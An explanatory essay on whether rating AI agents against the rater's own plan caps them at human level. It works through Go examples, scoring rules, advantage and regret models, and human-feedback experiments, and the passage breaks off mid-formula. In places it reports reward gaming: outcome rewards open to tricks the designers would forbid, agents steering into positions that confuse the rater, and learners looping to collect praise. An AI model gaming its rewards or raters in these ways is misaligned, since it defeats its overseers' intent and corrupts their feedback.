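# Rating AI agents against the rater's own plan, and whether this caps them at human level

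## The worry and the ideas needed to state it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another, such as moves in a game, edits to software, or steps in booking a trip. Developers often train agents on ratings. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, scores the agent's actions, and training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that score well. This works as long as the rater can tell good actions from bad ones, but it may fail when the agent finds a good action that the rater would never have taken.

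Suppose a strong amateur is rating a program that is playing Black in a game of Go. She would put the next stone in the corner, and she estimates that Black wins 60% of games from there. The program instead puts the stone far from any fighting. She cannot see the purpose of the move and marks it as a blunder, but it is the best move on the board, and the program would win 70% of the time after playing it. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls a similar move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which helped beat the champion Lee Sedol. Kahn adds that human evaluators might have given such a move a thumbs-down.

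### Policies, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, has exact terms for this problem. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (in Go, the position on the board) and takes an action $a$ (where to put the stone). Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. In Go the natural reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 at every other moment.

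An agent therefore needs some idea of where an action leads. The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the total reward to expect from that state onwards if the policy $\pi$ makes all the later choices. The value of an action is the same quantity with the first step fixed:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. (With $\gamma=1$ and a reward only for winning, the value of a stone is simply the chance of winning after it.) The advantage of an action is the difference

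$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

that is, how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would have done on average in the same state.

The superscript $\pi$ matters because a stone's advantage depends on which policy plays the rest of the game. Suppose the amateur had to take over after the odd stone. She would not know how to follow it up, and might win only 40% of the time, so under her own policy the stone has an advantage of 40 − 60 = −20 percentage points. If the program plays on instead, it wins 70% of the time after the odd stone and, say, the same 60% after the corner, which puts the odd stone 10 points ahead. Her low mark could therefore be accurate about what the stone would do for *her* and still be the wrong thing to train the program on.

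### From ratings to training

Winning a game is easy to define, but a clean table or a properly scrambled egg is much harder to put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the table and the egg to introduce its method of learning the reward from people's judgements. The method was intended to extend to tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

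Their agents played Atari video games and moved simulated robots, without access to the true score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The average answer took three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict these choices. It gives a number $\hat r$ to each moment of behaviour, adds up the numbers over a clip to get a total $R$, and turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

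$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. If it is higher by 3, the prediction rises to 95%. Training adjusts the network to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs.

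The agent meanwhile practises getting as much as it can of the reward that the reward model predicts, and its latest behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare. Because the reward model does nearly all the scoring, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Chatbots are trained in a related way. According to Kahn, a language model first learns to predict words from vast amounts of text, and then human evaluators give feedback on its outputs, sometimes only a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

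If nine raters in ten prefer the corner to the odd Go stone, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the odd stone about 2.2 lower (the natural logarithm of nine, ignoring the allowance for random answers). The agent may well try the odd stone during trial and error, but the predicted reward is low each time, and each update makes the agent less likely to play it. More comparisons do not help if the raters keep giving the same verdict. The calculation never includes the win that would have followed some hundred moves later.

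### The claim of a ceiling

The general form of the worry comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a preprint of a book chapter. David Silver worked on AlphaGo and led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They use the word "prejudgement" for rating in which an expert decides whether an action is good, or picks the best of several, without seeing the consequences. They write that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates.

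Silver and Sutton do not say what exceptions their "usually" allows for. A few pages later they drop the word and make a stronger claim, that training centred on human data has imposed a ceiling and agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This limits agents to what people already know, whereas the earlier claim limits them to what raters can appreciate.

A person's ability to judge a task can far exceed their ability to do it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. They suggest that such guidance may take a learner further than a demonstration alone would. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of comparisons to teach a simulated robot a backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for one by hand. So if ratings do set a ceiling, it should be at the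 level of what the raters can *recognise* as good, which may be well above what they can do themselves. That ceiling would still exclude the Go stone, because the rater could not recognise its merit either.

Silver and Sutton argue for the ceiling but do not test it. In one of their illustrations, an agent that had learned from human thoughts and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Getting past each stage took experiments on the real world. The illustration, though, describes an agent that copies human reasoning or matches expert answers. Ratings leave an agent more room to go beyond human answers, since a rater can like an answer that she would never have given.

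Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and in 2024 it reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that an agent can improve a great deal by learning from checked results. We can infer little from it about how well the same agent would have done by learning from ratings, because there was no agent trained that way to compare it with.

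### Judging before and after the consequences

Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards as a remedy. These are signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. The reward could come from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant, from exam results for a language tutor, and from measurements of tensile strength for an agent looking for stronger materials.

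They are explicit that people, not only instruments, can supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be tasty is also giving a human opinion, but is prejudging the cake because the opinion comes before anyone has tasted it.

This line is less clear than the cake example suggests. Christiano and colleagues' raters watched clips, so they saw the consequences that appeared within a second or two. A clip that short can show whether a robot doing a backflip lands on its feet, which is most of what matters, but it would show almost none of the consequences of a move in Go. The Future of Life Institute notes that the meaning of some of AlphaGo's moves became apparent only later in the game. Diet advice could take years to show results. The amount of prejudgement in a rating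 therefore depends on how long an action's consequences take to appear and how much of that time the rater sees.

Silver and Sutton's own scheme also relies on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which signals count. They sketch a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the signals are combined. The measured signals drive most of the learning, while a small amount of human feedback steers it. Silver and Sutton admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that moving away from human ways of thinking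 may make AI systems harder to interpret.

Both men have since left their jobs to work on learning from experience. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million. In *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the UK government's press release on the state's investment, one of the officials behind it calls the planned system a "superlearner" that would discover new knowledge from its own experience "rather than ours". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and that by September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. According to *Richard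 Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Sutton started his own laboratory in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time. All this shows how seriously investors take the idea, but it is not evidence that ratings set a ceiling.

Silver does not recommend the remedy everywhere. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, describes a panel in Heidelberg at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad discussed letting an agent control the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider. In principle the agent could learn from experience what works, but any mistake would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, another physicist on the panel, said that reinforcement learning does well where experiments are quick and essentially free, while even a harmless experiment on real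 equipment takes time and money. Silver agreed that the method belongs "in areas where mistakes are small", so that an agent can learn from small mistakes to avoid big ones. Mistakes at the collider could be large, so somebody has to judge an action there before the agent takes it.

### Three questions inside the claim

The claim that ratings cap an agent at human level conflates three separate points, one about arithmetic, one about how raters behave and one about safety.

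Suppose the Go rater does see this time that the odd stone is better than her own. If she must give full marks only to the stone she would have played, the program loses marks for the better one. If she instead scores each stone by how much better or worse it is than hers, the program earns a bonus for it. She knows the same thing in both cases, but the program learns to avoid the better stone under the first scale and to play it under the second. Silver and Sutton's argument concerns a rater who doesn't recognize the better strategy, and changing the scale won't make her recognize it. The remaining question is whether the form of the score can itself create a ceiling, one that would hold back an agent even under a rater who knew better.

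The worry depends on the assumption that when raters see an action they would not have taken, they compare it with their own plan and mark it down. They may do this, but they might also give the action the benefit of the doubt or be impressed by it for bad reasons, and an AI rater might behave differently from a human one. Only experiments on raters can show how they respond.

The remaining question is whether the ceiling can be raised without losing the protection that human judgement gives. Marking down actions that look like mistakes stops the Go program from playing its best move, but it also keeps the proton beam off the wall of the pipe. Rewarding outcomes instead removes that check. The agent then earns reward for anything that brings the outcome about, including tricks that the designers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

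## What each scoring rule teaches the agent

A single Go position shows how the scoring rules differ. The amateur is again rating a program, which this time has three moves to choose from.

- K is the move in her own plan. It wins 60% of games, whether she or the program plays the rest.
- B wins 70%, again whoever plays the rest. She would not have thought of it, but when she sees it on the board she judges it correctly.
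- G is another odd stone. It wins 90% if the program plays the rest and only 40% if she does. Asked how often the program would win after G, she guesses 50%.

### Four rules applied to three moves

To begin with, assume one-step training. Each move earns a score on the spot, and training makes the agent favour the move with the highest score, whatever later moves might earn. (Outcome reward is the exception, since its score arrives only when the game is over.) Write $\hat q(a)$ for the rater's estimate of the chance of winning after move $a$, so that $\hat q(K)=0.60$. The four rules are then:

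- match score: 1 for K and 0 for any other move
- capped shortfall score: $\min\left(0,\ \hat q(a)-\hat q(K)\right)$
- signed value score: $\hat q(a)-\hat q(K)$
- outcome reward: 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which averages out to the true chance of winning

| Scoring rule | K | B | G | What the agent learns to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match score | 1 | 0 | 0 | K |
| Capped shortfall score | 0 | 0 | −0.20 or −0.10 | K or B, which tie |
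| Signed value score | 0 | +0.10 | −0.20 or −0.10 | B |
| Outcome reward (average) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | G |

G has two entries wherever the rater has to estimate its value. If she pictures herself playing on, she gives it −0.20, which is accurate. If she pictures the program playing on, she gives it −0.10, but the correct value is +0.30. Either way, she ranks G below K and B.

Under the match score, B gets the same score as a blunder. The agent also loses marks over differences that do not matter, because when two moves are equally good it still has to learn which one the rater prefers. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that copy an expert. Such an agent has to reproduce even the expert's arbitrary choices, while one that learns the expert's values needs only enough information to do equally well. In the paper's experiments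 on simulated tasks, a value-based learner that could consult the expert while learning did better than learners that copied actions. Its lead was largest when its neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

Copying is still a sensible way to start. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group points out in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) that an untrained agent fails almost every time, so almost all the feedback it gets is the same. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a rater has to watch about a thousand before she sees one that deserves a good mark. The group therefore trained its agents by imitation first and left learning from ratings for later.

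The capped shortfall score gives K and B the same score, so an agent that began by copying the rater has no reason to switch from K to B. If her judgement varies from day to day, B scores lower than K. Suppose she puts B at 85% half the time and 55% the other half, averaging the correct 70%. The signed value score for B still averages +0.10. Under the cap, B scores 0 when she rates it high and −0.05 when she rates it low, so it averages −0.025 and the agent learns to avoid it.

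The cap does offer some protection when the rater overrates a move, though. Suppose a fourth move wins 30% of games, but she mistakes it for a 75% move. The signed value score gives this move +0.15, more than it gives B, so the agent learns to play it. Under the cap, the bad move only ties with K. A developer who worries more about bad moves that look good than about missing a few good ones might reasonably accept the cap, although the agent could still play the bad move when it ties.

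Outcome reward leads the agent to G because nobody has to understand the move. But it is slow, because each game gives only a win or a loss. The agent needs about 180 games with each of K and B before the gap between their win rates, 60% and 70%, is twice its standard error. A rater who judges B correctly can tell the agent that B is better with one mark. G's 90% win rate is also for a program that can follow the move up. A weaker program might do no better with G than the amateur does, and outcome reward would then favour B until the program's play improved.

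### Subtracting the plan and cutting off the scale

The signed value score compares every move with the rater's plan, and yet it does not hold the agent to the plan. Without the comparison B would score 0.70 and K 0.60. Subtracting 0.60 from both leaves B ahead by the same 0.10. In general,

$$\arg\max_a\left[\hat q(a)-c\right]=\arg\max_a \hat q(a)$$

for any number $c$ that does not depend on the move. Cutting the scale off at zero is a different operation, because it gives one and the same score to every move that is at least as good as the plan. Even half marks for beating the plan would put B back in front, with +0.05 against 0.

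This carries over to a whole game, where the amount to subtract changes from one position to the next. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, build on a result about "reward shaping" that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r'=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Any policy that is best under $r$ is also best under $r'$. Sun and colleagues set $\Phi$ to an estimate of how well an expert would do from each state. If the estimate is accurate, the new reward for an action equals, on average, the action's advantage over the expert's policy.

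### What accurate ratings guarantee

Suppose the rater accurately rates each action by how well she herself would do after it. An agent that always takes the action she rates highest does at least as well as she does. This is the policy improvement theorem, which *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) calls one of the fundamental results of the field.

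The proof replaces the rater's decisions with the agent's, one at a time. Let $\pi$ be her policy and $\pi'$ the agent's. In the first state the agent's choice is at least as good as hers, provided that she plays on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)\le Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

The same inequality holds in the next state, so letting the agent choose there too, instead of the rater, cannot lower the right-hand side. Repeating this at every later state turns the right-hand side into $V^{\pi'}(s)$, the value of letting the agent make every decision.

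*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes training agents one step at a time on a rater's foresight, applies the theorem to ratings (Theorem C.4). It describes imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and choosing by the expert's values as a 1-step improvement. In the Go position, this is the difference between K and B.

Their Theorem C.3 assumes a rater with ideal foresight, who scores each action by what the best possible policy would achieve after it. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in every state then follows an optimal policy. If 90% is the best anyone could do after G, this rater would put G 30 points above K, and one-step training would be enough to teach the agent to choose G over K. The result, which Farquhar and colleagues call an "existence proof", shows that one-step training need not cap the agent at human level, but it doesn't make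 such a rater easier to find.

Real raters make errors. If every action value is wrong by at most $e$, an agent that chooses by those values can end up worse than the rater, but by no more than

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Barreto and colleagues prove this for an agent that picks the best of several policies' values, and they note that the penalty is the same with a single policy. The factor of 2 arises because the rater may rate a bad action $e$ too high and a good one $e$ too low, so the agent can lose up to $2e$ by picking the wrong one. The agent can lose this much at every step, and with discounting the total is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. For $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 0.20. For $\gamma=0.99$, which suits tasks of about a hundred steps, the limit rises to 2, which guarantees nothing in a game where values run from 0 to 1.

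*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) suggests smaller steps to address this danger. The agent follows its old policy most of the time and the apparently better one with a small probability $\alpha$. It then improves as long as the new choices have a positive advantage on average over the states the old policy visits, even if some of them are mistakes. If that average is $\mathbb{A}$ and the largest possible reward is $R$, the right $\alpha$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$, on a scale where values run from 0 to $R$. The gains may be tiny, since an average advantage of 0.1 with $R=1$ guarantees only 0.00125.

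All of this concerns how far the agent might fall below its rater. The amateur's 40-point error about G makes the program miss a better move, but it does not make the program worse than she is.

### Adding up the scores over a whole game

One-step training stops at B, even with accurate values, because the accurate value of G under the rater's own play is 40%. An agent can get further if it trains on the sum of its scores over the whole game. The scores can still compare each move with her plan. The reason is an identity called the performance difference lemma:

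$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Suppose we score each move the agent makes by its true advantage over the rater's policy, then add up the scores. The average total is exactly how much better the agent is than the rater.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. On average, each advantage equals $r_t+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)$. When we add these up, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so only the agent's rewards and the starting value $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ are left.

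We can check this on G. With $\gamma=1$ and a reward only for winning, a move's advantage is the change in how often *she* would win if she took over. She would win 60% of the time from the starting position and 40% after G, so G scores −0.20. Suppose the program then plays two strong moves, which raise her chances to 65% and then to 90%. Each scores +0.25, so the three moves total −0.20 + 0.50 = +0.30, which is the true difference between the program's 90% and her 60%.

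B totals +0.10 and K totals 0, so the program learns to play G, although the rater marks G down every time. She only has to notice, two moves later, that she would now be happy to take over the position, and she never has to understand G itself.

Whether training favors G or B depends on how many moves ahead it looks. Over one move, G has −0.20 against B's +0.10. Over two moves it has +0.05, which is still behind B, and over three it has +0.30. Sun and colleagues show more generally that if the expert's values are off by $\varepsilon$ from the best possible ones, a one-step agent can fall short of the best policy by an amount proportional to $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Looking $k$ steps ahead reduces the worst case to about $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$, up to a constant factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ falls from 9 at one step to 1.4 at five steps and 0.5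 at ten. In simulated control tasks with an imperfect expert, their multi-step method learned significantly better policies than an earlier one-step method.

Comparing an agent with the rater's plan does not by itself cap the agent at her level. The agent stays near her level if it has to match her actions, if the scale gives no extra credit for beating her plan, or if training with her value estimates looks only one step ahead. It may also stay there if her estimates are wrong and nothing later in the game corrects them.

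If each score is the rater's estimate of the position after the move minus her estimate before it, and the last estimate is the actual result, then her errors in the middle of the game cancel, just as the true values do. Even if she put the position after G at 10%, the program would earn back the lost marks by the time it won.

Summing the advantages to the end, however, is equivalent to rewarding the outcome. Sun and colleagues point out that the sum equals the original total reward minus a starting value that the agent cannot change, so finding the best policy is as hard as before. The sum is also just as open to reward hacking, because a trick that raises the final reward raises the sum by the same amount.

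Sums also mislead if each score mixes two policies. In the lemma, the policy that plays on after a move is also the one the move is compared with. Suppose the rater has learned to forecast the program perfectly and scores each move by the program's chances minus her own. G gets 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30, the first follow-up gets 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50, and the second gets 0.90 − 0.65 = +0.25. The total is +1.05, although the true gain is 0.30. The program could collect such points by steering into positions that confuse her but not it, without winning any more often. When training adds up the scores, she does better to keep estimating how she herself would do from each position.

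### Rating the improved agent again

One-step training can also reach G if it gets a second round. After the first round, the program plays B from the starting position. Suppose it has also practised from the position after G, where it learned the two strong follow-ups because each improves even the rater's own chances. Its new policy would then win 90% of games after G, although it never chooses G. If the second round rates each move by how the *new* policy would do after it, G gets 0.90 and B gets 0.70, so the program learns to choose G.

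This loop of evaluating a policy, improving on it and evaluating the result is called policy iteration. According to Barreto and colleagues, repeating it leads to an optimal policy under certain conditions. In the Go example, the ratings have to reflect the program's current policy. If the amateur keeps rating each move by how she would do after it, G stays at 40% and the program stays at B, however many rounds are run. To rate the new policy, she would have to forecast its play, or somebody would have to record how its games turn out.

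The program also has to reach the position after G, which it never will if it always plays B. Kakade and Langford avoid this problem by assuming that training can start from a wide spread of states. In their example of training without that assumption, an agent moves at random along a chain of 50 states, where two of its three actions lead away from the goal, and needs about $10^{15}$ steps to get there.

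### Regret: how far from the best

A rater could also measure actions from the best possible action, and leave her own plan out of it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people do something like this when they compare two clips of behaviour. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\left[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\right]=-\sum_t A^{*}(s_t,a_t),$$

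where the star means that an optimal policy plays on. It is zero if every action in the clip is optimal, positive if any is not, and never below zero. The chance that a person prefers one clip to another then follows the formula of Christiano and colleagues, with regret (and its sign reversed) in place of the summed reward.

As with the capped shortfall score, no move can score better than zero on regret. This cap does no harm if the rater knows which move is best, because no other move can beat it. With true values, G has a regret of 0, B of 0.20 and K of 0.30, which is the right order. The order is wrong if the rater is mistaken about the best move. An amateur who thinks B is the best move and G is a 50% move will give regrets of 0 to B, 0.10 to K and 0.20 to G. Knox and colleagues assume that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal when they see it, and expect this to be less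 true where people have less expertise. The amateur fails to recognise G as optimal, whereas a rater who fits the regret model would recognise it and so would not set a ceiling on the agent.

It does explain how a rater can judge a clip by where the clip leads. In one illustration, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. If people only added up the reward within each clip, they would prefer the car that is about to crash. Summed reward doesn't help in the middle of a Go game either, because every clip there has a reward of zero.

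Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret reveal which policies are optimal, while comparisons made by summed reward may not. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A rater who always prefers the higher summed reward ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her answers never show whether to gamble. A rater who compares by regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11, even in a clip where the agent lost, and prefers the safe option if the prize is 9.

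They then tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. The regret model predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the choices people actually made probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. The lead was modest, and both models left much of what people chose unexplained. When Knox and colleagues trained agents on the choices, those trained with the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often from small amounts of data, while agents trained with either model reached it when data was plentiful.

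If people judge by regret but developers assume that people add up rewards, the reward model learns the advantage $A^{*}$, and the developers then use it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this mistake. If the learned advantage is exact, the mistake should not change which actions look best, since optimal actions score 0 in every state and all others score less. The distinction may also matter less for chatbots than one would expect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 proof that the usual way of fine-tuning chatbots on human preferences follows from either model of how people judge.

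### Who the rater thinks will carry on

The amateur's two scores for G differ only because she imagines a different player finishing the game. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) builds a theory of ratings around this idea. It replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy the rater believes the agent will have after training.

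Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If the rater expects perfect driving, she will prefer the short road, and a car that learns her preference but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. The ideal belief is therefore whichever one leads to the best policy that training can produce from the available clips, and it need not be a belief in perfect driving. Dandekar and colleagues prove that a belief that is off by $\delta$ about one action makes the trained policy worse by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The proof assumes noiseless ratings and a policy that is consistent with all of them.

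A simulation on a seven-by-seven grid measured how raters' wrong beliefs about an agent affect its score. Reaching the goal added 200 points, falling off the cliff subtracted 200 and each step subtracted 1. The agents differed in how often they acted at random, and the raters had right or wrong beliefs about how often. An agent that never acted at random scored 7.92 on average when its raters knew this, and 3.47 when they thought half its actions would be random. Overconfidence also lowered scores. An agent that acted at random half the time scored −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who thought it never did. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was the agent with 10% random actions, which did better with raters who believed it had none.

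The human study was also about driving. Participants first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had watched the crashes gave more cautious ratings than people who had watched the good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen crashes would be the more cautious rater 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

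This is fair evidence that beliefs about an agent can shift ratings of it, but the sample was much reduced. Quality checks excluded 113 of the 259 participants, and random removals to equalize the groups left 46 in each. The analysis used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident. The instructions also told participants that their preferences would be used to improve the car, which probably encouraged them to think about what it might do next.

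Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and, where training and rating alternate, periodically showing them its latest behaviour. Raters could also be told about its strengths. In the Go position, G scores higher than K once the amateur puts the program's chances after G above 60%, and higher than B once she puts them above 70%. Telling her truthfully how strong the program is might raise her estimate enough, without explaining the move. But she would then give the same benefit of the doubt to a real blunder, because it would look the same to her as G.

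## How people and AI judges score what they would not have done

So far the amateur has marked moves by whatever rule we gave her. Real raters usually get a slider or a pair of buttons and decide for themselves what a good mark means. Whether they hold an agent back depends on what they compare its actions with, and on whether they score actions they would never have chosen too high or too low.

### Training a virtual dog

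In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues describe two things a dog owner might mean by giving a biscuit. She may intend it as a reward in the technical sense, something the dog will try to maximize. Or she may intend it as a comment, "that was right", and expect the dog to work out from her comments what she wants. The difference shows only over several actions, when a dog that only wants biscuits can earn them by walking in circles.

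The experiments used a grid of nine squares. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and was supposed to reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, staying out of a garden that filled the other four squares. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the fuller account. In it, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and rated every step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). The 24 steps covered every possible move on the grid, so the researchers could calculate the total reward a dog would get on any route.

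One such route goes up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden, and left to the starting square. The dog gets rewards for three good steps, punishments for its time in the garden, and usually another reward for coming out. The loop earned +1.20 on average. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that made at least one loop a net reward, and 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Only one person's feedback would have worked for a dog that was seeking reward.

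These loops also show that the marks were not advantages over some fixed plan. If people had scored each step by how much it improved the dog's prospects, the gains and losses would have canceled by the time the dog was back where it started. The marks would then add up to zero, or to less than zero if time matters. The performance difference lemma depends on this same cancellation. A total of +1.20 means that people praised progress more than they punished its undoing, so a developer who adds up human marks cannot rely on the lemma.

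What kind of learner would do well on such feedback? Ho and colleagues built one that treats each mark as evidence about the policy the teacher has in mind, $\pi^*$. After a history $h$ of states $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and marks $f_i$, it works out

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

and takes the action that this policy most probably contains. They then had 180 people each train a learner for ten rounds. Some got a learner of this kind, and the others got one of four versions that tried to maximise their reward.

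All the learners learned to stay on the path, but people could teach the whole task only to those that treated feedback as a comment on their actions. The reward-seekers walked back and forth collecting praise and never went into the house, and their trainers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps in response. A simulated teacher that mainly rewarded reaching the house could train every one of these learners, so the failure came from how people gave feedback. Two further experiments, one with learners that never acted at random and one that showed children instead of dogs, had similar results.

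The learner that copes best with natural feedback tries to reconstruct the teacher's plan and follow it. This has the same effect as scoring the agent on how closely it matches the plan, although nobody used such a score. Such an agent has no reason to go beyond the plan, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will surpass its rater.

The raters were less strict. The researchers grouped the 39 people by their pattern of marks. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, 16 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house, and the remaining eight fell into smaller groups. When asked what they were teaching, five of the 16 didn't mention the house, but the other 11 knew where the dog was supposed to go. The marks of all 16 look more like the capped shortfall score, where everything acceptable gets roughly the same. A dog trained that way can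 leave the plan without penalty, but it gains nothing by finding a better route.

The instructions in these experiments correctly told people which path was best, so no dog could have found a better one. The experiments show how people score departures from the best plan, but they leave open how people would score a departure that improves on their plan, like the odd Go move.

### A yardstick that moves with the learner

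Under the match score, a correct answer also earns the same mark every time, but people don't mark that way. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 37 people trained a single dog over eight rounds. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got. As the dog improved, people gave smaller rewards for the same correct steps, and the loop through the garden now earned only +0.67. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven rounds in a row. By then the loop earned about +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although each correct step still earned something.

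Perhaps the raters were just getting bored. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this more directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by showing people the same step after different histories. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each worker that their dog was already bad, alright or good at this. For two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog made the detour, and the researchers compared the scores workers gave its first step.

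On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had been bad gave the step an average of +9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The first group's ratings were significantly higher than those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

If people had compared the step only with the ideal route, the three averages should have been about equal. If they had compared it only with what the dog used to do, an alright dog making its usual detour should have scored around zero, and the good dog's lapse should have scored worst. The averages fit neither pattern. I think people combine the two comparisons, keeping the ideal in mind but giving credit to a learner that is getting closer to it.

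MacGlashan and colleagues put more weight on credit for improvement. They propose that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current policy, whereas the regret model compares every action with the best possible one. Their proposal would explain why praise fades, since an action the learner always takes is no longer an improvement. It would also explain why people praise a mediocre step from a badly performing dog but punish the same step once the dog has improved.

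Their training method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds on this idea. After each action the trainer gives feedback $f$, and the agent changes the numbers $\theta$ that control its policy by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)},$$

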